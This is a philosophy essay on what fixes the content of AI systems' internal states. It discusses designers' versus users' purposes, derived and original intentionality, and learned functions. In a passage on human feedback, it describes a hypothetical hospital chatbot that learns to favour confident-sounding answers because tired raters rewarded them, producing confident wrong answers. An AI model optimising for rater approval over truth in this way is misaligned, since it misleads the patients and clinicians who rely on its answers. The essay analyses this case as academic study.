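The minerals also differ from B because they only form plates or fail to, and aren't about anything. B has to carry information about one thing in particular, and there are several candidates. *The Concept of Representation in ML* illustrates the problem with the example of a dog. When someone sees a dog, light reflected from it forms an image on her retina, which leads to a pattern of activity in her brain. It is unclear why that activity should represent the dog rather than the light or the image. B similarly carries information about whether an item is edible and about whether it has a certain look. Either kind of information could help the robot gather edible mushrooms,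 and C alone doesn't determine which kind B has to carry.

Williams's account of misrepresentation suggests a way to choose. He holds that when a component fails to carry the information it should, it fails to contribute to what the system is for. This favours "edible", because B would then fail along with the robot when faced with a lookalike. If B's job were to indicate the look, it would do that job perfectly while the robot picked something useless. But we now choose the content by asking what would have to be true for the robot's behaviour to turn out as people wanted, which is very close to principle D. Deployment functions improve on D by replacing loose desires with purposes, but they still seem to need D's way of picking out a condition.

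Parts that have stopped helping are also a problem for C. Suppose the lookalikes take over the wood until they are the only things that trigger B. B then contributes nothing to gathering edible mushrooms. Read literally, C implies that B has no deployment function and so cannot misrepresent anything, which is odd when every occurrence of B leads to a mistake.

Williams speaks of a component's "characteristic contribution", so he presumably doesn't mean us to apply C afresh at every moment. If "characteristic" means usual, we get the same odd result in a wood full of lookalikes. If it refers to what B did in the past, the theory depends on history again. It might be better to ask what B would contribute in the conditions for which people intended the robot. They meant it for woods where B is a good guide to edibility, so B keeps its function when the wood changes. The purpose of the whole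 would then determine both the task and the conditions for judging the parts.

### Whose purposes count

Definition W refers to people who design, deploy or use a system, but these may be different people with different purposes. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some philosophers think that designers' intentions determine what an artefact is for, while others think its users' practices and goals do.

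In the PNAS article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers and identifies who makes the decisions at each. He wants courts to be able to decide who should answer for an AI system's harmful outputs, and he doesn't offer a theory of what its internal states are about. His layers are still useful for listing the people whose intentions might matter. The last column applies the layers to a mushroom robot that a restaurant has bought.

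| Layer | Who acts | In the case of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developers | Engineers decide to reward items that pass the scanner |
| Training | Developers | Engineers choose the 1,000 items in the training set |
| Deployment | Providers and deployers | The restaurant sends the robot into a particular wood |
| Use | Users | A cook asks for mushrooms for tonight's soup |
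| Oversight | Users and operators | Someone checks the basket and corrects the robot |

Hilbert holds that a person's responsibility for an output depends on how specifically they intended it and on what they knew or should have known. He compares a language model to a die with a vast number of sides. The company that makes the model chooses how likely each side is but doesn't choose which one comes up. A user who asks for something particular may intend the result more specifically, and so may bear more of the responsibility.

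Content can't be divided between designers and users the way a court divides responsibility. If mushrooms picked by a robot make a diner ill, a court might hold the developer responsible for 60 per cent of the damages and the restaurant for 40 per cent. When it can't separate their contributions, it can make each of them liable for the whole amount. But when the museum's robot picks a poisonous lookalike, B is wrong if it means "edible" and right if it means "poisonous lookalike". B can't be 60 per cent wrong on the grounds that the engineers had a larger part in making the robot than the museum did.

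We could say that B has two contents, one for the engineers and one for the museum. W allows this, since the robot has one function from its designers and another from its users. This might even be sensible for a map, since a hiker and a historian can read different things from the same line. But to know whether the robot was mistaken, we need to know whose purpose takes priority.

Williams doesn't give a rule for this in the abstract, but his requirement of explanatory relevance suggests that users' purposes take priority. He prefers deployment functions because researchers care about the tasks that people currently use a model for. If that is a good reason to set aside the roles that training gave a network's parts, it is also a reason to set aside engineers' purposes that nobody shares any more. The museum's purpose would then determine what B means, just as the Panamanian operator's purpose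 determines what Q means.

Designers and users can want very different things from the same network. Suppose one company trains a network to predict the next word because good predictions help it to compress text. It wants the network to predict whatever an author wrote, whether or not it is true. Another company acquires the network and deploys it to answer questions about geography. The network has a state that occurs in response to questions about the capital of France and makes "Paris" the likely next word. This state represents that the word "Paris" comes next if the first company's aims fix its content, but that Paris is the capital of France if the second company's aims do. Williams asks in his abstract whether the states of language models represent things such as grapefruits and governments or only words and syntactic structures. If deployment functions fix content, the answer to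 his question may depend on who is running the model.

This is a problem for the designer-desire thesis because the engineers who wrote the reward function are only one group whose purposes count, and the purposes of people who arrived after training can override theirs. A defender could reply that most people buy machines to do what the makers built them to do. That is true of most robot vacuum cleaners, so the thesis will often give the same answer as an account based on use, but it does so because the owner and the engineers happen to agree.

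The defender could instead extend principle D to cover the desires of deployers and users. This would give up the best answer to the objection that the engineers' desire isn't a cause inside the robot. That answer was that the engineers' desire helped to shape the robot's training, but the museum's desire played no part in the training. The museum's desire explains why the robot is in a certain part of the wood, but not why B makes the robot pick things.

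### Raters, new purposes and dead makers

For many language models, the engineers don't decide the reward for each answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training uses their judgements as the reward signal. These raters may have little interest in what the model is for. Suppose a company trains a chatbot for hospitals and tells its raters to reward accurate answers, but late in the day they get tired and start giving high marks to any answer that sounds confident. Training then gives the chatbot a state, T, that responds to how confident a draft answer sounds and makes the chatbot more likely to use that draft.

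Under the designer-desire thesis, it is hard to identify the relevant desire here. The raters supplied the judgements, but they mostly wanted to finish work. The company wanted accurate answers, but the judgements only partly reflected this. For Williams, what the raters wanted doesn't matter unless they count among the system's designers. The hospital uses the chatbot to answer medical questions accurately, and a state that carries information about drug doses has the function of carrying it because this helps the chatbot answer accurately.

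T is a harder case for Williams. It doesn't help the chatbot answer accurately and sometimes makes things worse, so by C it has no deployment function connected with accuracy. On his account, it then seems to represent nothing. But a researcher trying to find out why the chatbot gives confident wrong answers would want to say that T represents how confident an answer sounds. Predicting failures and correcting bad behaviour are among the purposes Williams mentions in support of his view. To explain this failure, we may have to look at what training rewarded. The question remains open even among people who work on it together, since P1, a Danish AI research centre, has a programme that includes Williams and lists the role of designers' and users' intentions among its research questions.

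Companies also use one model to produce the reward signal for another. Hilbert argues that this lengthens the chain of human intentions without breaking it, since people still give the supervising model its task. That may be enough for questions of legal responsibility. The longer chain matters for questions of content, though, because it leaves the engineers further from any particular answer while the hospital's purpose stays the same.

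A change of purpose doesn't always change what a state represents. Millions of people may use the same language model, some to check facts and others to write novels or advertisements. It would be strange if the state connected with the capital of France meant something different in each conversation. Williams's account allows it to mean the same thing in all of them, because the state can contribute to many different uses by carrying the same information. Even someone who wants a believable lie about Paris benefits from a model that carries accurate information about the city, since a lie that got everything wrong would not be believed. The museum's robot is different because the museum wants B to respond to the things that the engineers wanted the robot to leave alone.

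A user's power to change a state's content is also limited. Dennett mentions using a coin-checking device as a doorstop. By C, Q would then have no function connected with holding the door open, because Q contributes nothing to that. A user can't make Q mean "the door is open" just by deciding that it does. The component must already do something that serves the new purpose.

Accounts based on what people now want face a problem when the makers die. Statutes raise a similar problem, since many people with different aims contribute to them and courts may apply them long after those people have died. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that artefacts can exist without an author's intention as long as people use them in a way that gives them a function and maintains it. It also describes how users can ascribe an intention to a lawmaking body once that body has followed the right procedure,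 such as a parliamentary vote. Similarly, if a team of engineers disagree about which mushrooms the robot should pick but all sign off on a specification, a buyer could treat it as stating what the robot is for, whatever each engineer privately wanted.

If the engineers then die, their robot can still have a function because people use it. But suppose the restaurant closes and everyone forgets the robot, which runs on solar power and keeps collecting mushrooms. If past intentions are enough, B still means "edible" because somebody designed the robot to gather edible mushrooms. If only current use counts, B stopped meaning anything when people stopped using the robot, even though it kept picking the same mushrooms.

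## The view that borrowed content is not the content of a belief

Some philosophers hold that the content a machine takes from its makers or users is not the content of a belief. They can agree that the mushroom robot is for gathering edible mushrooms, and even that B is right or wrong by that standard, but they deny that the robot believes anything. A woman who believes that her kettle is on will go on believing it even if everyone she knows forgets that she exists. If B can stop meaning "edible" because a restaurant has closed, its content depends on other people in a way that the content of her belief does not.

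They reject the designer-desire thesis because Principle D gives B its content through the engineers' desires, which makes that content derived. They argue that beliefs have original content, so B is not a belief. A defender of D can hardly deny that B's content is derived, since D refers to the engineers. The dispute is about why a belief should need original content, and philosophers who think it does give different reasons.

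### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes three things people may mean when they talk as if something were about something else. Jafarov (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Searle, lists them as intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. In Searle's examples, someone who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty. Her thirst is a desire to drink, regardless of how anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. The French sentence *J'ai soif* means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who calls his lawn thirsty is talking as if the lawn wanted water. The lawn wants nothing, and as-if intentionality is the absence of intentionality rather than a weak kind of it.

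It is not obvious where B belongs in this scheme. French speakers use *J'ai soif* to tell each other something, but nobody uses B that way, and the engineers may not know that it exists. B helps them get the mushrooms they want, but a corkscrew helps its owner get wine without being about wine. If the engineers wired up a lamp to come on whenever B occurred, and read the lamp as "edible", the lamp would have derived content. Without something like the lamp, Searle could say that B's meaning is no more real than the lawn's thirst. D would then fail to give B even derived content, because wanting a result from a machine is not the same as using its states as signs.

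The reward function is a simpler case, because the engineers did write it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks that a speech act gets its conditions of success from the psychological state behind it. Someone who shuts the door has obeyed the order "Shut the door" because a shut door is what the speaker wanted. The reward function is something like a standing order to collect items that pass the scanner, and it gets its meaning from the people who wrote it. But orders and labels don't have beliefs. If a cook writes "salt" on a jar of sugar, the label is false, but the jar hasn't made a mistake. Someone who shares Searle's view can treat D as a proposal to label B with whatever the engineers hoped B would respond to.

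In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that makers can assign content to an AI system's states as freely as people can write labels. They argue that a perverse programmer could not turn a stop-sign detector into a giraffe detector. D seems to allow something very similar. Suppose an engineer wants gold, mistakes the mushroom scanner for a gold detector and trains exactly the same robot. Picking an item would give him what he wants only if the item were gold. D then implies that B means "this is gold" and that all 750 of its occurrences are false. It is more natural to say that he failed to build a gold detector than that he built one that has never been right. A defender of D could require B to carry some information about what the engineers want, as Williams does for deployment functions, but the content would then no longer depend on desire alone.

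Haugeland's term "original" is weaker than Searle's "intrinsic", because it leaves open whether a state's content depends on its surroundings. Haugeland once wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. D appeals to the engineers' desires because the mushroom robot has none, so it comes close to assuming the same about that robot.

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, because a person could carry out the same steps without having that intentionality. In his example, someone in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese questions, and people outside who read the answers think the person inside speaks Chinese. We can imagine a clerk in the mushroom robot who does the network's sums by hand. He works through columns of numbers and presses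 one of two buttons without ever learning what the numbers concern, and the engineers' wish for edible mushrooms doesn't give him a belief about mushrooms.

A critic can reply that the belief belongs to the whole robot, not the clerk. Searle answered the same reply to his Chinese room argument by saying that the person could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, leaving no larger system. That answer is less convincing for the robot, which also has a camera and an arm. Still, it's hard to see why someone else's desire should turn a system of camera, clerk and arm into a believer if it wasn't one already.

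### Doorbells and bacteria

Like Searle, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is a kind of computation, set artefacts apart. Dennett recalls a discussion of how a state can misrepresent something, in which he proposed starting with a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor immediately objected that the example was irrelevant. He said Searle was right about one thing: artefacts like that have only derived intentionality.

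This was a remark in conversation, not an argument, but it bears on Fodor's question of what makes a thought wrong when nobody outside the thinker has decided what the thought is for. The vending machine is wrong about the slug because its owners want quarters, so we can't use it to answer that question. The same is true of the mushroom robot if its mistakes are mistakes only because of what the engineers want.

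Dretske gave the fullest reasons for the same conclusion. Feser (2010), in a blog post on theories of intentionality, explains them with Dretske's example of a doorbell. If the wiring works, the ringing shows that someone has pressed the button, much as smoke shows that there is fire. If a short circuit sets the bell off, the ringing doesn't show that anyone is at the door. Dretske calls this kind of meaning natural, and nothing can mean something false in this sense.

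We do say that the faulty bell is wrong, because its function is to signal that someone is at the door. Dretske calls this functional meaning, and it allows for error. But we gave the bell its function, and if our purposes had been different, we might have given it a different meaning. Dretske therefore holds that meaning that rests on an assigned function is "tainted" by the purposes, intentions and beliefs of the people who assign the function. The content that D gives to B is tainted in the same way.

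The taint matters to Dretske because of what he wanted a theory of content to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that theories that base content on functions usually try to complete the sentence "R has the content C because..." without words such as "intend" or "want", which would need the same explanation. D relies on what the engineers want, but its defender doesn't claim to explain where content comes from. A theory of how banknotes get their value may take people's desires for granted without implying that the notes are worthless. By itself, the taint makes D useless for Dretske's project but doesn't settle whether B is a belief.

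Dretske looked for functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and found candidates in biology. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this sends them downwards, away from surface water containing oxygen that would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacteria can swim up into the oxygen and die. The bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and the magnets seem to be for that, even though nobody designed them to do it.

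B serves no need of this kind. A robot that brought back only poisonous lookalikes would run just as well as one that brought back edible mushrooms, so only the diners would be harmed. Dretske allowed that a machine might acquire functions of its own by learning, but he thought it could not have any when it was first created.

Even a natural function may not be enough for belief. It is not clear whether the bacterium's magnets are supposed to indicate safe water or only the direction of the magnetic field. If they indicate only the direction of the field, the bar magnet causes no error. The same problem arose with "edible" and "will pass the scanner", but here there are no engineers to consult. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues more generally that Dretske's functional meaning doesn't get us from objective relations in the world to the sort of intentionality that beliefs have. If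 Slater is right, freeing B's content from the engineers' purposes would not be enough to make B a belief.

### Whether a state means anything to the machine

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies Searle's distinction to large language models and argues that they are not the right kind of thing to hold morally responsible. According to Keshet, a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and regard its actions as its own. This requires intrinsic intentionality, and language models have only the derived kind.

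Keshet illustrates the distinction with a person's thought and a thermometer's reading. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that displays 22°C has no grasp of temperature. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is "not mistaken but malfunctioning", and the reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

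On this account, the mushroom robot's 60 errors would be faults rather than false beliefs. But "malfunctioning" describes the 50 lookalikes poorly. Nothing in the robot broke when it entered the wood, and it picked the lookalikes because it was working as training had left it. A thermometer that isn't faulty can also give a misleading reading if someone hangs it in direct sunlight to measure air temperature. So we need a notion of error that requires neither a mistaken belief nor a broken part. D can supply one, whether or not B is a belief.

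Keshet gives reasons for placing language models on the derived side. Their training rewards predicting the next word, so it captures regularities in how people write and not the conditions under which sentences are true. Keshet also draws on the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet thinks models that take in pictures or sound are not much better off, because studies suggest that they still rely mainly on text. None of these reasons applies to the mushroom robot, which uses no text and whose training depended on mushrooms in front of a camera. Only the comparison with the thermometer would put B on the derived side.

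Keshet defines the distinction and gives examples but doesn't argue for it. In an appendix, Keshet considers the objection, associated with Dennett, that a system is a believer if treating it as one works well. Keshet answers that this treatment is "predictive and pragmatic rather than ontological", meaning that it helps us anticipate the system without establishing what the system is really like. Dennett denies that there is a deeper fact to establish, so the answer assumes what he disputes. The appendix also covers functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Keshet replies that playing the role doesn't by itself show that a state is meaningful for the system, but a functionalist would dispute this too.

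The definition conflates two ideas, that intrinsic intentionality is independent of outside interpretation and that it has meaning for the subject. The bacterium's magnets plausibly have their function whatever anyone thinks about them, but few people would say that they mean anything to the bacterium. A machine could likewise meet one condition without the other, so showing that B's content depends on the engineers is different from showing that B means nothing to the robot.

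### Consciousness as the source of content

Some philosophers explain meaning for a subject in terms of consciousness, a view that Anderson (2012) calls phenomenal intentionality in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*. On this view, a state can have genuine, underived content only if the system that has it is conscious or could be. Anderson's formulation is that a system believes that p if and only if it is conscious that p, or could be. David Bourget, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have defended views on which original content comes from consciousness.

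On Anderson's formulation, D plays no role in fixing what a machine's beliefs are about. If the mushroom robot isn't conscious and couldn't become so, it believes nothing, whatever its engineers want. If it is conscious, its own experience gives its beliefs their content, so the engineers' desires aren't needed.

Searle also ties intrinsic intentionality to consciousness, and his argument for this bears on the choice between "edible" and "will pass the scanner". A belief represents things under some aspects and not others. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although any glass of one is a glass of the other. Searle thinks that facts about behaviour or the brain, described from outside, can't capture this difference, and that an unconscious state has an aspect only because it could become conscious. D selects "edible" on the basis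 of how the engineers think of the items they want. Searle could reply that the engineers think of mushrooms under this aspect, but the robot doesn't think of them under any aspect.

Anderson tells a story in which an owner gives a robot's states a new meaning to suit himself. John spends his family's fortune on a robot named Robby and sends it to a distant planet to mine a medicinal compound. Robby has a built-in setting that works like a desire for the compound. After several years the market for the compound collapses, and John moves Robby to another planet that is rich in an industrial solvent. By luck, the sensors that detected the compound now respond to the solvent. When Robby reports about 4 kilograms of the compound between half a metre and three quarters of a metre down, there are actually 40 pounds of the solvent between 50 and 75 feet down.

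John buys a translation device for three dollars and fits it between Robby's language system and its voice, so everyone hears correct reports about the solvent. A second device on the microphones translates in the other direction. Inside, Robby still produces the sentence that it wants to extract the medicine. John says he has repaired a defect in how Robby's words connect to the world.

In a companion case, someone kidnaps his neighbour Sally and takes her to an alien planet. Her senses fail there, so she thinks she is at home growing flowers when she is actually mining the solvent. The kidnapper puts the same two devices in her brain and says he has repaired her too. Nobody would accept that, because Sally believes she is growing flowers and her kidnapper's plans have no bearing on what she believes. Anderson concludes that a system has genuine beliefs only if we have to take its interests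 into account. On the moral theory he adopts for the argument, this depends on conscious states such as pain and pleasure.

The two cases are good evidence that we let an owner decide what a machine's states mean more readily than we let anyone decide what a person's states mean, but they are weaker evidence about why. Sally, unlike Robby, is conscious, but she also has desires that no one gave her for their own purposes. Under Whyte's principle R, her wish to grow flowers could explain what she believes without any mention of consciousness. If Robby's built-in setting really is a desire for the medicine, R implies that Robby has been wrong about every deposit since landing, regardless of what John prefers to hear.

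Kriegel's account gives the engineers a larger possible role. He holds that content begins with conscious states, but that a state that isn't conscious can still have content if a suitable interpreter would ascribe it. The engineers might be such interpreters, since they know what the robot is for and can watch it work, and they might well ascribe the content "edible" to B. B's content would then be derivative, because it would depend on what a conscious interpreter would ascribe to B.

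This would help D less than its defenders might hope, because an interpreter doesn't have to want edible mushrooms. An engineer who had come to hate the project, or a biologist with no connection to it, could interpret B just as well as someone who wanted to eat the mushrooms. The interpretation would then fix the content, and the engineers' desires would only be evidence about how to interpret the robot, as a company's records might be.

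Kriegel's account also casts doubt on the claim that derived content can't be the content of a belief. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although she isn't thinking about it. If content begins with consciousness and reaches other states through interpretation, her belief has derived content too. We could deny that she believes anything about Paris until she wakes up, but that seems implausible. Otherwise some beliefs have derived content, and we need another reason to deny that B is a belief. Anderson's formulation provides one, because the sleeper could become conscious of her belief and the robot presumably couldn't become conscious of B.

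### Content that comes from others and still belongs to the believer

Most of what people believe comes from other people. Suppose a hypnotist persuades a man that there is a spider in his shoe. The belief originates in the hypnotist's intentions, but it is the man's belief, and because of it he won't put the shoe on. A defender of D might likewise say that the engineers gave B its content, but B now belongs to the robot and controls what it does.

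The comparison fails because the hypnotist's wishes were only a cause of the belief. If he had said the same words while secretly hoping the man would think of a scorpion, the man would still believe that there was a spider. Under D, the engineers' desires are more than a cause, because B's content changes with what they want even when the training stays the same. To make B's content the robot's own, as the man's belief is his, we would have to give up D and say that training fixed the content regardless of what the engineers wanted.

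But human beliefs sometimes depend on other people in the stronger way too. The philosopher Tyler Burge describes a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints, so his belief is false. In another community, doctors might use the same word for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. An exact double of the patient who lived there would say the same words but have a true belief about something other than arthritis. What the patient believes depends partly on how other people use a word, but nobody concludes from this that he lacks beliefs about his own leg.

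Burge's patient therefore has a belief whose content is not wholly original, so the premise that all beliefs have original content is too strong. Its defenders could instead claim that a believer must have some original content, even if other people fix the rest. The patient has plenty of other beliefs, and he defers to doctors about one word and would withdraw his claim if the doctor corrected him. The robot doesn't defer to its engineers about anything, and according to D all its content comes from them. This weaker premise seems plausible and still counts against D.

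*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to avoid the issue by separating what a system has from how the system got it. It identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs over some domain. A brain and a trained network can both contain such a structure, so the paper rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both. On this account, the structure's origin matters only to a further question about understanding. This does not help decide what B means, because someone first has to say whether picking a lookalike counts as a correct output.

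Cappelen and Dever are more cautious about what they can show. One of their headings groups "derived intentionality" with loose talk and hyperbole, as ways to explain why people describe AI systems as thinking or speaking if they don't literally do either. They don't claim to refute the sceptic who favours such an explanation. Their more modest aim in *Making AI Intelligible* is to work out what could make some statements about the content of AI states true, as a counterweight to dismissing all such statements.

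Cappelen and Dever ask why we take talk of content more seriously for people than for pocket calculators. They answer that such talk helps us make sense of the many complicated ways people act, while an account of a calculator's circuits tells us all we want to know about it. Advanced AI systems also act in complicated ways that a description of their smallest parts does little to explain, so they think it is unfair to compare these systems to calculators. The vacuum cleaner with its table of estimates is closer to the calculator, since we could predict its next turn from two numbers. The mushroom robot, whose network its own engineers can't read, is closer to the advanced AI systems.

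This gives us a reason to look for content in machines, but it doesn't show whether that content is original. Searle could accept that talk of machine content is useful while insisting that it is as-if talk. Cappelen and Dever have since gone much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes what they call their "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT can know, believe and desire things. If that is true, we can apply principle R to ChatGPT's own desires, and we don't need the engineers' desires to determine what it believes.

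## The view that learning gives the machine content of its own

Some philosophers think that a machine can have content of its own even if it has no desires. On their view, the engineers start the training, and the training fixes what the machine's states are about. Training keeps some internal states because of their effects, and producing those effects becomes each state's learned function, or what it is for. If this is right, the mushroom robot's state B has its content because of what happened in training, whatever the engineers hoped for.

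### The bird and the red pellets

Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and he thought that learning could supply them. Butlin sets out his account of action as three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

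Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system must already enter a certain state when red pellets are in view, or it would have nothing to connect with pecking. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat. This strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking, until the bird pecks whenever the state occurs. The third condition excludes coincidences. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would seldom have brought food, and the bird would not have formed the habit.

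The bird now uses the state to find pellets, so Dretske says that the state represents them, and he is even willing to say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it. This belief can be false. If someone later scatters red beads on the ground, the state will occur and the bird will peck. Because the state's function is to indicate pellets, it misrepresents the beads. This is a mistake even if nobody outside the bird intends or interprets anything.

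Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning has to make the connection, since evolution or design could make the same one. One reply is that far too many things would then count as agents. A thermostat has a state that tracks low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have a state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself and suggests adding that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. The person who wires a thermostat knows what the metal strip will respond to, but the mushroom robot's engineers may not know that B exists.

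The robot seems to meet Dretske's conditions. B correlates with the items that earn a point, and training connected B to picking because of that correlation.

### Whether an artefact can acquire original content

Dennett tested Dretske's view with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She climbs into a hibernation capsule and leaves a robot to guard it until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make new plans while she sleeps. If artefacts can only have derived content, the robot never really plans anything, however well it copes.

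Dretske replied in a letter that some of the robot's states would probably acquire functions of their own during its first days or years of service. Any functions the engineers had provided for would be merely assigned, even if the engineers had predicted the robot's surroundings perfectly. He thought people could create an artefact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

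Dretske seemed to take this back in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), where he denied that genuine intelligence could be artificial. According to Butlin, his reason was that intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in artificial networks in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. The two positions may be compatible if "artificial" applies only to what the makers put into a machine. Whatever a robot learned for itself would then not be artificial, so it could have genuine intelligence through learning.

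A reply in the same journal issue, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), questions whether the makers have to leave so much to learning. It distinguishes between acquiring a state that represents something and having a state that comes to represent something. Engineers could give a machine states "destined" to represent particular things. They might, for example, build B into the mushroom robot by hand and leave training to connect it to the arm. They could then predict what B would represent, but neither their prediction nor their desire would give B its content, just as an acorn doesn't grow into an oak because the person who planted it expects or wants one.

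### Learning from later effects

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet gives each category a probability for an image, and the training program then adjusts the network to make the correct label more probable. A pattern of activity in the network might come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training would connect the pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet would then meet all three conditions, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal.

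AlexNet's answers have no effect on which images it receives next, and its training method could not use such effects if there were any. But the moves of DQN, the Atari-playing program, change what appears on the screen. After each move, DQN receives the change in the score but not the correct move. Some moves score nothing but lead to positions where high scores are possible, so DQN has to learn which moves are worth making for the points they make possible later. The vacuum cleaner learned to drive left in the same way, because doing so brought it to the dock.

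Butlin builds this difference into what he calls the instrumental view:

(I) A system is an agent if and only if it at least sometimes responds to different inputs with different outputs because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it responds to information about how outputs affect later inputs and functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on its history. We could use AlexNet's kind of training to make a network copy every move DQN makes, but Butlin says this network would not be an agent, because its training would compare each move with DQN's regardless of where the move led.

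Some systems that learn from rewards also fail the test. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program has to find out which of several actions brings the most reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin says that such programs are generally not agents. By the same reasoning, the mushroom robot isn't an agent if it judges one item after another and its picks don't affect which item comes next. It would have a better claim to agency if it had to find its own way through the wood, where a long, unrewarded walk might lead to a good patch.

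B could still have content if the robot failed Butlin's test. His paper is about agency, and a pattern in AlexNet may represent pandas even if AlexNet isn't an agent. The test matters more to whether B is a belief, because principle R requires a belief to work with desires. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

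### Functions and goals

Butlin explains the difference between AlexNet and DQN by comparing learning with natural selection. A common view in the philosophy of biology is that the function of a part of an organism is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Selection acts on the traits of a population, while learning acts on the features of a single system, such as the connections in a network. In both cases, these traits or features determine what happens in response to the environment, and feedback from the environment determines which of them last. A feature that lasts because it has a certain effect then has the function of producing that effect.

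Goals require more than functions do. In reinforcement learning, the system uses information about which outputs lead to which feedback, and changes itself in ways that usually increase its reward. We can therefore explain some of its outputs by how they tend to contribute to greater reward over an episode. For Butlin, this gives the whole system a goal, while functions can belong to its parts. He doesn't mean that DQN has a goal in mind, as a person might. But if he is right, a machine could have something close enough to a desire to take the place of desire in principle R, without relying on anyone else's desires.

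This comparison needs limits, since things can last because of their effects without having functions. A gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people isn't its function. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, avoids this result by listing the processes that can create functions. An outcome is a stabilised function of a system if natural selection or learning has systematically favoured it, or if it has directly helped an organism stay alive. Shea also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions.

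Shea's example is a mountain chickadee that can find the food she has hidden from many starting points and in varied conditions. Finding food has kept her alive and taught her to look for it again, and natural selection favoured ancestors that could do the same. In nature, robust outcomes tend to go with such histories and with internal states that track the relevant parts of the environment. He thinks talk of representation is so useful because recognising this combination in an animal lets us predict a great deal about it. The gas hose has neither the robust behaviour nor the internal states.

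Shea holds that learning can be enough by itself to give an animal a new function. His example is a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, although this does nothing to keep it alive and puts it at an evolutionary disadvantage. This is a reply to the complaint that mushrooms are of no use to the robot, since a learned outcome doesn't have to benefit the learner. But Shea regards such cases as marginal, and thinks that if they were the only ones in nature, representation would probably not be an important way of explaining behaviour.

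### Language models and human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models have content of their own, even though many learn only from text and never encounter the things it describes, which makes them seem less likely to acquire content through learning. On their account, a state with content must carry information about the world and have a suitable history of learning or selection. They think a model can meet the first requirement through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Language models extend this chain of testimony by learning from what people write.

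Coelho Mollo and Millière find it harder to show that a model meets the second requirement. When a model is trained to predict the next word, its success depends only on the text. Human feedback introduces a different standard, because workers rank the model's answers according to written instructions that usually ask for truthfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then rewards the language model for answers the second model would rank highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and therefore misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

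They do not think access to pictures would be enough. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, seems to them a worse candidate than a text-only model trained with human feedback, because CLIP's training included no comparable standard of truth. They also deny that content must be extrinsic if it depends on people. How a state came to have its meaning is a separate question from whether it has that meaning independently of interpreters. Someone may learn about uranium from a teacher at school, but her thoughts about it don't need the teacher to interpret them.

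Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything or have mental states, so their argument doesn't show that the models have beliefs. They also treat ratings rather too readily as a guide to truth. If a rater thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she will reward the answer "Sydney". Training favours whatever answers the raters approve of, so it favours true answers only as far as raters recognise them as true. We might therefore say that the model's learned function is to produce answers that raters will approve of, and that truthfulness is a function the company assigns in its instructions.

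This less flattering description would help explain what the hospital chatbot's state T represents. T seemed to represent nothing if deployment functions fix content. But training kept T because confident drafts earned high marks, so T can have the learned function of indicating how confident a draft sounds.

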